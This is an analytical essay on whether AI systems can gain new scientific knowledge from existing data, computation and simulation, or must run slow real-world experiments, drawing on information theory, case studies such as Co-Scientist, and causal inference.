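# The limits of simulation and training data for knowledge acquisition by AI systems

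## What is the dispute about?

Science advances partly by reasoning about what people already know and partly by trying something and seeing what happens. AI systems make the reasoning faster and cheaper, and people disagree about how much faster that makes science as a whole. Some expect a capable enough system could get most new knowledge from existing data and computer simulations. Others think it would have to run new experiments, and that many of these take as long as the cells, animals or materials in them take to respond.

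Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued for the need for experiments in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. The essay criticizes the idea of the Singularity, in which an AI smarter than humans would design a smarter one still, and so on, until technical problems were solved so quickly that nobody today could imagine the result. Kelly quotes an account of how the first days would go. The AI absorbs all the spare computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later, it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape that a newly designed chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains, and two days later FedEx delivers a set of proteins. When mixed together, they assemble into a microscopic device, controlled by sound, that can build more advanced devices.

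The slowest thing in this story is the courier. Nobody tests a protein, finds that it clumps in water, and orders a different one.

Kelly diagnoses "a confusion between intelligence and work", for two reasons. First, the necessary data do not exist yet. He argues that no intelligence could find out how the human body works just by reading and contemplating the whole scientific literature, because arriving at the right hypothesis takes a great many real experiments. His plainest example is particle physics, where physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a collider. Second, most experiments on living things take days, months or years to give a result, and a faster mind does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly accepts that computers will simulate atoms and cells very fast, but someone has to check the simulations against real cells, which takes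 as long as the cells' own processes take.

In the essay, Kelly accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could well arrive by 2045, and he has no doubt that it would speed up science. But he denies that discoveries would follow at once, or even within the year. He does not say how large the speed-up would be, and he gives no figures for how much of a research programme is spent waiting for results. A reader could accept his argument and still expect fifty years of medical progress in ten. His general view has stayed the same since. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (August 2026), he still credits scientific progress to new instruments such as the microscope and the telescope, though he now counts AI among them.

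### The reply

*Think Twice* (2013), a long response, reduces the dispute to two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than people are used to.

The argument about data draws on history. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight came in 1783. People had lenses for some two thousand years before anyone used them to make a microscope. In such cases nobody combined what was already available, so a greater intelligence might need far less new evidence than humans do, perhaps learning from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

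That ratio is an illustration, not an estimate, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Think Twice* cites a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. But they recognised him because they had seen pictures of him before. The same number of pixels would not have taught them what a stranger looks like. The balloon and the lens are better evidence, but a curious person could have tested both easily. They provide little evidence about facts that take a collider or a five-year trial to establish.

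On speed, the reply lists four ways to get more out of experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many side by side, and choose the most useful ones. Its best example is a robotic screening machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and measures how each compound's effect changes with the dose. With cheaper robots, one could fill warehouses with such machines. Experiments could also be made smaller. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights off the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and repeat the test thousands of times. Because a cell's metabolism is slow, *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that mimic the cell's processes and run faster. But such a network would itself be a stand-in, and somebody would have to check it against a cell.

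When its author announced *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed along similar lines. One wrote that a superintelligence could combine existing data far better than people can, without any new experiments. Another replied that as a civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts hold it back, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, still defend the protein-by-post scenario. They address objections like Kelly's in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, and they compare the situation to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times faster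 than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it two and a half times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster, because the hour in the store remains.

They answer that better thinking can also shorten the time spent on experiments. A good enough reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the result. It may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or replace one slow test with many rough ones run in parallel. It may run several tests at once and untangle the combined data afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Human scientists do all of these things, so the list is credible, but it does not show how much experimental time would remain. The site's companion page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, calls the engineering of molecular machines mostly a cognitive challenge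 and gives as a best guess that the testing phase will not be very long.

### Three claims in one argument

Kelly's argument conflates three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The *information claim* is that some facts are not in existing data. The *fidelity claim* is that simulations and trained models have the same gaps as their sources. The *time claim* is that many experiments take calendar time, which thinking cannot shorten.

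An invented example helps distinguish them. A company has a compound that might slow a brain disease that takes about ten years to disable a patient. The company wants to know whether people who take the compound can still walk after five years.

To answer this question, an AI system can draw on its training data, the examples it learned from, which include published papers, chemical databases and perhaps patient files. If nobody has taken the compound, none of this data shows what it does in a person. If doctors have prescribed it for another illness, their files are observational data, which record what happened without the investigator intervening. Such files help, but the patients who got the prescription may have been healthier to begin with than those who didn't. In an experiment, the investigator intervenes on part of the physical world and measures what happens. Here, that would mean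 randomly giving volunteers either the compound or a dummy pill and testing how well they all walk five years later.

The information claim is that, for some questions, the existing data fit more than one answer. A cleverer reader of the same data might estimate the odds of each answer better but could not determine which is correct. This claim is stronger than saying that nobody has recorded the answer, because an unrecorded fact can still follow from existing records, as the date of the next eclipse follows from the dates of past ones.

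The company might try to compute what it cannot look up. A simulation is a computation that steps a model of a system forward to predict what the real system would do, and the company could simulate the compound's passage through the blood and into the brain. If each run is slow, it can train an emulator, a network that imitates the simulation's output with much less computation. But if the modellers did not know that an enzyme in the liver turns the compound into a poison, no number of runs will reveal the poison, and an emulator trained on those runs will not predict it either.

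Kelly added a general version of this point in 2017, when he returned to thinkism in an essay for the magazine *Backchannel*. He wrote that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. Even if he is right, this limits simulation less than it seems to, because a simulation can leave out whatever doesn't affect the answer. Engineers design sound bridges without modelling individual atoms, and they know the atoms can be left out because people have loaded, measured and sometimes broken a great many real bridges.

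*Think Twice* also uses bridge design as its example of knowledge that has become routine, and it accepts that physical experiments have to verify a model before a mind can rely on it and run it at millions of times real speed. A reader of Kelly's Substack copy of *Thinkism* made a similar case for "digital twins", detailed computer models of particular real systems. The reader wrote that experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking, though it will not cover everything. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much of biology will become as routine as bridge design than about how simulation works. The sceptical view has current support among researchers. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a "reality gap" as a significant barrier that scaling alone may not cross.

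The remaining claim is about time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman lists what sets the pace in a laboratory like his. Cell lines have to grow, mouse colonies take many months to breed to the right genotype, and some animal models of disease give no meaningful results until the animals have aged. He also lists ethics approvals and data agreements, which take months too. The time claim doesn't cover these, because a change of rules could shorten them.

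The dispute also concerns the length of experiments more than their number. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory can run in a given time. The 1,536-compound machine has very high throughput, but its 1,536 tests finish no sooner than a single test would. How long the research takes depends on the number of rounds. A round is one experiment, or a batch run side by side, whose results researchers need before they can choose the next.

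Say that the company needs four rounds of two years each, because every result decides which variant of the compound to try next, and that its scientists spend six months thinking after each round. The programme takes

4 × (2 + 0.5) = 10 years.

Instant thinking brings that down to eight years, and a thousandfold rise in throughput does not by itself reduce it further. Higher throughput helps if the company can test in one batch what it would otherwise have tried in sequence. With ten thousand variants in the first batch, perhaps two rounds are enough, and the answer comes in four years. *Think Twice* is therefore right that parallel experiments and better choices can save a lot of time. But its suggestion that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds rather than months goes well beyond its own examples. A test that tracks two years of disease still takes two years unless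 a quicker measurement can replace the slow one.

Kelly's conclusion follows only if all three claims hold for the same question. If existing records already show whether the compound works, nobody has to wait for a trial. If they don't, but a simulation is faithful enough, the company can compute the answer. Even when an experiment is necessary, it may take only a second, as when an engineer measures the current through a new transistor. So even if the information claim is true of both mice and transistors, the time claim may be true only of mice.

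This makes the dispute hard to settle with general observations about the world. The economics writer Noah Smith writes in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, on his blog Noahpinion, that AI now solves long-open problems in mathematics while daily life looks much the same. Kelly predicted something similar. But mathematical proofs need no experiments, so those successes are not evidence against his view. The lack of change in daily life is only weak evidence for it, since slow institutions would explain it equally well. Smith reports that explanation too, along with the more radical one that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns.

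### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of how fast advanced AI would change medicine and technology depend on how often all three claims are true at once. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. She is quoted in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, as Walker recounts in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. But Amodei also names factors that limit what intelligence can do, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are limits to how fast such change can happen. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has worked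 out how long any particular technology would take to build, even on generous assumptions about the AI.

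## What can be learned from existing data by computation alone?

The information claim has an exact counterpart in information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Call the fact that somebody wants to know W, for world, and the data they hold D. The *mutual information* between the two, written I(W;D), is the amount by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about W on average. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Now let a person or a machine compute something from D, by any method at all, and call the result K, for knowledge. The *data processing inequality* is then

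I(W;K) ≤ I(W;D).

K depends on W only through D, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from K. D and K together are therefore exactly as informative about W as D alone. They are also at least as informative as K alone, because having more data never reduces what one could know. So K cannot be more informative about W than D is.

Suppose a fair coin lands in an empty room, and a cleaner sweeps it into a jar before any person or sensor has detected which side was up. Let W be the result, heads or tails. Given every newspaper, satellite image and laboratory notebook in the world, the probability of heads is still one half, so I(W;D) is zero. I(W;K) is therefore also zero, and a superintelligence guessing from those records would be right half the time, the same as anyone else.

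If a microphone records the toss, and heads sounds just different enough from tails for the best possible listener to guess right six times in ten, the recording contains about 0.03 bits of information about the outcome. Better software can extract information that a poor listener misses, but no software can guess right more than six times in ten on average.

The inequality doesn't indicate how large I(W;D) is for a drug or an alloy, which is what Kelly and his critics disagree about. Few facts are as isolated as the one about the coin. Most leave traces in other data, sometimes where nobody has thought to look, so better analysis can find new things in old data. The inequality also holds only while the data stay fixed, and a system that takes its own measurement has a new D.

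### What computation adds

Anyone who knows the number 8,051 has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about its prime factors, because only one pair of primes multiplies to it. Most people still have to do some work to find 83 and 97. No known method would let an ordinary computer factor a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes in a lifetime. The inequality doesn't account for this work because it compares how much a reader with unlimited computing power, which no real reader has, could learn from D and from K.

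Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure what the inequality leaves out. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its only inputs were the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, both simple to describe, so by Shannon's measure the trained program contains almost no information. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is also very low. Yet AlphaZero plays better than any human, and its network takes up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to the assumption of unlimited computing power. With unlimited power, one could work out every good opening from the rules alone, but anyone with less gains something from running the algorithm for thousands of hours.

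Their measure, *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity), describes how much structure a learner with a limited computing budget can find in data. Fix a time limit T. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and add up two costs in bits. One is the length of the program, |P|. The other is the number of bits needed on average to write down the data with the help of the program's predictions. Call the program with the lowest total P\*. Then

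epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P\*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, which measures how much pattern is worth writing down. Entropy is whatever still looks random to that learner. A long string of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a single line that gives every toss even odds. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has hardly any of either. Data has high epiplexity only when the best program for it is long and detailed.

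Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate epiplexity from the training record. Their simpler estimate is the area between the network's error curve and its final error level. This area is small if the network learns the data at once or never improves.

The researchers tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because its output looks random to any learner with a realistic amount of computing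 power. With rule 54 they kept improving as the researchers added computing power. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so how much a learner gains from a computation depends heavily on the computation chosen.

In a second experiment with rule 54, networks with little computing power seemed to learn a growing number of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, a network that worked through the steps one at a time did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. It had probably found the short rule and was applying it. The weaker networks needed more concepts because they lacked the computing power to work out the answer directly. People who study Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, similarly rely on concepts such as "gliders", patterns that cross the grid, although the rules apply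 only to individual cells.

Epiplexity measures learnable structure, which need not include any new fact about the world. A network trained on rule 54 has learned a great deal about the rule, but not whether anything in nature follows it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure a model learns may be useless for a particular task. In one of their tests, they trained models on chess games written with the final position before the moves, which is harder to predict than the usual order and has higher epiplexity. These models later judged which side was ahead more accurately than models trained on the usual order, but they did no better at chess puzzles.

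If a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data precisely enough, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. But the simulation would need the right laws and starting conditions, which someone would first have to obtain. In practice, models that train repeatedly on their own output can get worse. Computation alone also cannot recover the result of an unrecorded coin toss.

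### Games and mathematics

Chess suits pure computation because its rules define the whole domain. A game that AlphaZero plays against itself is a real game of chess, so the simulation leaves nothing out. The rules already determine the best move in any position, so I(W;D) is as large as it can be and only the computing remains. A program that tried to discover medicines by self-play would need a rule for which compounds cure the patient, and nobody knows that rule.

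Mathematics shares this advantage, since a theorem follows from its axioms whatever happens in the outside world. A second advantage is that although finding a proof can take years, a computer can check every step of one written in a formal language such as Lean. A system can therefore try many wrong proofs, because the checker will reject them without anyone having to run an experiment.

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines* reports that leading models now outperform human experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. It also reports that the company's AlphaEvolve helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems left by Paul Erdős. AlphaEvolve generates many candidate algorithms, keeps those that score highest, and uses them to generate the next set.

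In February 2026, mathematicians held the first round of the First Proof challenge, with ten research problems that they had kept unpublished. Aletheia, another system from the company, solved six within the week allowed, the best result of the contest. No model could have seen the problems in training, so this is good evidence that a machine can reach mathematical results nobody has written down for it. However, Aletheia checks its proofs in ordinary language, which can miss errors that Lean would catch.

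Mathematicians now have trouble keeping up with AI's output. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Unlike Kelly's bottleneck, which involves waiting for cells to grow, this one would ease with more checking software.

Some theoretical physics works the same way. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists results in which language models found formulas for scattering amplitudes, which determine the probability of each outcome when particles collide. Deriving such a formula from an accepted theory is mathematics, but testing the theory still requires a collider.

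### Physics from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the boldest claims for computation without experiments in *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay built around a short story. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, and a second message of the same kind begins ten years later. Each message is one frame of a film from another universe. By the third frame, physicists have worked out much of how things move in five-dimensional space.

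Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence, "hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time.

He accepts the data processing inequality. He also grants that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks people who hear that there is a limit assume it is near human performance. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data.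 It would need infinite computing power.

The story is poor evidence, since its author was free to choose a universe whose laws can be inferred from three frames. The humans in it also rely on experiments more than its moral suggests. Before they solve the aliens' version of protein folding, they get onto the aliens' internet and read some of their physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

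titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply concedes quite a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its middle move further than those near its edge, and some vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. A good reasoner could infer from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that objects can change speed. But after that each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

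Three frames contain little information about gravity. A webcam takes about 30 frames a second, so an apple released at the first frame falls about half a centimetre by the second and 2.2 centimetres by the third. The three positions give two distances, and the difference between them gives one number, the apple's acceleration. Even this number is in unknown units, because the system doesn't know how large an apple is or how much time passes between frames. Checking whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. Many theories fit the three frames equally well, including several on titotal's list.

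| Theory | What three frames would show | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is in a rocket that is speeding up | Downward acceleration | Apples falling in the opposite direction on the far side of the Earth |
| The ground pulls everything with a constant force per unit of mass | The same | Measurements at great heights |
| Masses attract, and the pull falls with the cube of distance | The same | The orbits of the planets |
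| Newton: the pull falls with the square of distance | The same | Small errors in its prediction of Mercury's orbit |
| General relativity | The same | Mercury's orbit, and starlight bending near the Sun |

The theories differ slightly even over the length of a fall. Under Newton's law, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million over one metre of height, and under an inverse-cube law by about five. The correction from general relativity is smaller, less than one part in a billion. A camera that can make out a millimetre in a metre is far too coarse to detect these differences.

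Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, shows what follows:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)] × [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)].

When both theories predict the same frames, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. The ranking then depends entirely on which theories the system considered simpler to begin with. As titotal argues, simplicity doesn't favour the truth here. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the system has to assume an object out of view some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, while a rocket or a constant pull would explain it without that assumption.

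Two apples in the same picture attract each other, but too weakly to see. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass, but the argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. More video would not necessarily average out the wind's effect, because two apples side by side may change the flow of air so that it draws them together. The effect of the wind could then be mistaken for gravity, a problem known as confounding.

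Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory over two centuries ago. To isolate this force from others, he needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

titotal ends with a trick. The article opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get general relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

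In Yudkowsky's defense, the equations of general relativity fit into less than a kilobyte, while a photograph holds megabytes, so a search through all short programs would reach the theory. But the search would also reach it before seeing any frames, along with a huge number of false theories. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, and on that reading he may be right. titotal deliberately argues against a stronger reading, in which the system deduces the theory and can rely on it. Three frames of an apple are not enough for that, however intelligent the system is.

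This is weak evidence about the limits of real AI systems, as titotal accepts, because those systems can look up general relativity on Wikipedia, along with the results of centuries of measurement.

### Could a machine have found relativity in the library?

A fairer test would give the machine everything physicists had published before a discovery and nothing published after it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a test of this kind for superintelligence, with the theory of relativity as one example of the insights a system should reproduce.

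General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is a good test case because the earlier literature contained a clue. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The test would therefore mainly measure whether a machine could do the reasoning. But a machine that wrote down Einstein's equations in 1911 would have had only part of the evidence for them, because astronomers first measured the bending of starlight by the Sun during an eclipse in 1919.

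There is little evidence from actual trials. In *A Thought‑Experiment Challenge*, AI Explorer describes how the AI researcher Alec Radford tested a language model trained only on physics literature up to 1911. The post attributes the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The account is anonymous and second-hand, and too weak to support any conclusion about what such models can do.

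Results from such a test would also need careful interpretation. A model could succeed because a later edition of an old textbook introduced modern physics into its training data, or because a question that asked for a theory of curved space revealed much of the answer. It could fail because it never learned to reason well, since there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern language model normally trains on. A success with neither leak would be much more informative, because it would show that physicists had yet to find a major theory that could already be derived from the published record. That would support Yudkowsky's view of human inefficiency.

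Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find AI examples of the first two but list only a question mark for the third. In one example, a program searched for equations that fit the data and found a candidate formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. They argue that deep new theories often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood, whereas neural networks do best with plenty of data. But they attribute the pattern partly to what researchers choose to build, since accurate prediction is immediately useful. Their survey is therefore better evidence of current research priorities than of the limits of computation.

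### Finds in the published literature

The best-known discovery made by reading predates modern AI. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Swanson combined these findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

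A small controlled trial published in 1989 partly supported him. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had only Raynaud's, but did not clearly help those who also had another disease. The trial showed which patients benefited from a treatment that the papers had only suggested was promising.

AI systems now do this kind of reading on a much larger scale. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system built on the Gemini language models. A scientist gives it a research goal in plain English. Several AI agents then search the literature, propose and criticise hypotheses, rank them in a tournament, and refine the best ones.

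Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose steadily as it spent more time computing. But the ratings come from the system's own tournament, so the rise shows that it judged its later ideas to be better, not necessarily that more of them were true. In a small blind comparison, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, while random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5.

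Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind reports that he picked two candidates from his own knowledge, while the AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the system's drugs worked and neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to establish much, though. If two of the five work and the drugs are divided at random, both will be among the system's three picks 30 per cent of the time.

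The full study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, covers 25 drugs, which the researchers tested on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two drugs proposed by the AI system worked, as did three already known to act against fibrosis. One of the system's two, the cancer drug vorinostat, reduced by 91 per cent a set of scarring-related changes in how cells pack their DNA. The researchers got a good short list from the literature, but they needed the organoid tests to learn which drugs on it worked. Those tests cannot show whether vorinostat helps a patient's liver.

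The superbug case has drawn more attention. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the team found in 2023 that a cf-PICI builds its own capsid, the "head" of a virus particle, but lacks the tail it needs to get into another cell. Later experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Some take tails from different phage species, which lets them move into new bacterial species because the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.

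Penadés's team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not yet published the answer when he put the question to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days the system returned five hypotheses, and the first was the one his team had confirmed. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, his team reports that some of the other hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

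However, Co-Scientist had been given strong hints, including the team's 2023 paper, which had already reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it missed a restriction that the researchers had taken for granted.

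The question also contained a hint for the AI system. Penadés's team asked how cf-PICIs come to exist across different bacterial species, and biologists had to look at real bacteria to know that they do. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in research, that the human scientist's part can now shrink largely to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it, but in this case setting the goal drew on years of laboratory work.

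Even so, Co-Scientist was useful. It put the right explanation first when the published papers did not establish it, and testing that explanation earlier might have saved the team years. They would still have had to test it, because Co-Scientist offered five explanations, and Penadés knew the first was right from experiments his team had already done.

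## When does only a new experiment settle the question?

A hospital has the records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Half took a drug, and 80 per cent of them recovered, compared with only 20 per cent of the others. The hospital wants to know how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug.

In story A, the drug works. Half the patients happen to live near a pharmacy that stocks it, and taking it raises their chance of recovery from 20 to 80 per cent. In story B, the drug does nothing. Half the patients have a mild form of the illness, though no doctor has noticed this. All 500 of them recover, and none of the 500 with the severe form do. The mildly ill patients are fit enough to travel to the pharmacy, so 400 of them take the drug, compared with 100 of the severely ill.

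| Patients out of 1,000 | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and recovered | 400 | 400 |
| Took the drug and did not recover | 100 | 100 |
| Went without and recovered | 100 | 100 |
| Went without and did not recover | 400 | 400 |
| Would recover if everyone took the drug | 800 | 500 |
| Would recover if nobody took the drug | 200 | 500 |

The hospital has only the first four rows, which are the same in both stories. Like the frames of the falling apple, they don't change the odds between the two explanations. Story B is a case of confounding because a common cause, the mild form, affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. This makes the drug appear to cause the recoveries.

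The records do narrow the range of possible effects. If everyone took the drug, 400 of the 500 who had already taken it would still recover. Anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might recover, so the total would be between 400 and 900. By the same reasoning, between 100 and 600 would recover if nobody took it. The drug could therefore add as many as 800 recoveries or prevent as many as 200. Records of a million similar patients would leave the range just as wide in percentage terms.

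An experiment with a hundred patients would be plenty to tell the two stories apart. If the hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, the mild form will be about equally common in both groups. In story A, about 80 per cent of the treated group and 20 per cent of the untreated group will recover. In story B, about half of each group will.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers predicting one observation from another, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that she took the drug, written P(recovery | drug). Doing covers the results of an intervention, such as how likely she is to recover if she is given the drug, written P(recovery | do(drug)). In story B the first probability is 80 per cent and the second is 50 per cent.

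*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses a dice game to show how observing a value differs from setting it. Someone rolls two dice and announces only their sum and their difference. A player who hears that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if a prankster changes the announced sum to 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 only one time in six, as for any roll.

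Imagining means working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Even a perfect trial can leave open whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose 80 per cent of patients in a trial recover on the drug and 20 per cent recover without it. At least two explanations fit these results. The drug may cure 60 per cent of patients and harm nobody, in which case a quarter of those who recovered on it would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure 80 per cent and keep the other 20 per cent ill when they would have recovered without it, in which case none of those who recovered on it would have recovered anyway.

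Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. They represent a system as a set of rules, each of which sets one variable from some of the others and from background chance. For almost every such system, complete data from one level leave at least some questions at the next level open. Here "almost every" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. They note that neither more computing nor more data from the lower level would close this gap.

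The theorem concerns what data imply without further assumptions, so some questions about interventions can still be answered. Someone who already knows the rules, as physicists do for the motion of the planets, can calculate what an intervention would do.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a language model from learning about interventions from its training data, which include reports of many clinical trials and laboratory experiments. A model can learn from these reports what happened when somebody intervened. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* therefore overstates the limits of training data when it argues that scaling up a model can only teach it correlations, and that knowledge of interventions has to come from interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model of it. The difficulty is with interventions that nobody has tried and whose effects can't be inferred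 from those of past interventions.

### Getting causes out of old records

Researchers often draw causal conclusions without running an experiment. Wang, Richardson and Robins point out in *Causal Inference* (2025) that this requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations alone.

One common assumption is that the investigator has measured every important common cause. Suppose a new blood test distinguishes the mild form from the severe one, and the hospital has kept everyone's samples. It can now compare like with like. If story B is true, all the mildly ill patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, and none of the severely ill did. To predict what would happen if everyone took it, the hospital weights each form by its share of all patients:

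P(recovery | do(drug)) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The misleading figure of 80 per cent came from weighting the two forms by their shares among those who chose the drug, 0.8 and 0.2. The correction works only if no other hidden cause remains, which the records can't confirm. Also, some patients with each form must have taken the drug and others not. If every mildly ill patient and no severely ill patient had taken it, the blood test would not have helped.

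Researchers can write their causal assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) worked out exactly when such a diagram and lower-level data are enough to compute the answer to a causal question. For a given diagram, researchers can therefore determine whether any analysis of that data could replace the experiment. But they often rely on earlier experiments to decide which arrows to draw.

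Observational data can sometimes show which way a causal arrow points. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs on a timer that is unrelated to rain. Among mornings when the grass is wet, a dry night makes it much more likely that the sprinkler ran. When two unrelated things become related in this way once a third is known, both are normally causes of the third. This inference assumes that no hidden cause produces the pattern.

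In a natural experiment, an accident determines who gets a treatment, much as a coin toss would in a planned experiment. Suppose a delivery failure once left the pharmacy without the drug for three months. During the shortage, overall recovery would have fallen from 50 per cent to 20 in story A, but stayed at 50 in story B. The hospital could use its old files to find out which story is true, provided that the patients who fell ill in those months were otherwise like the rest.

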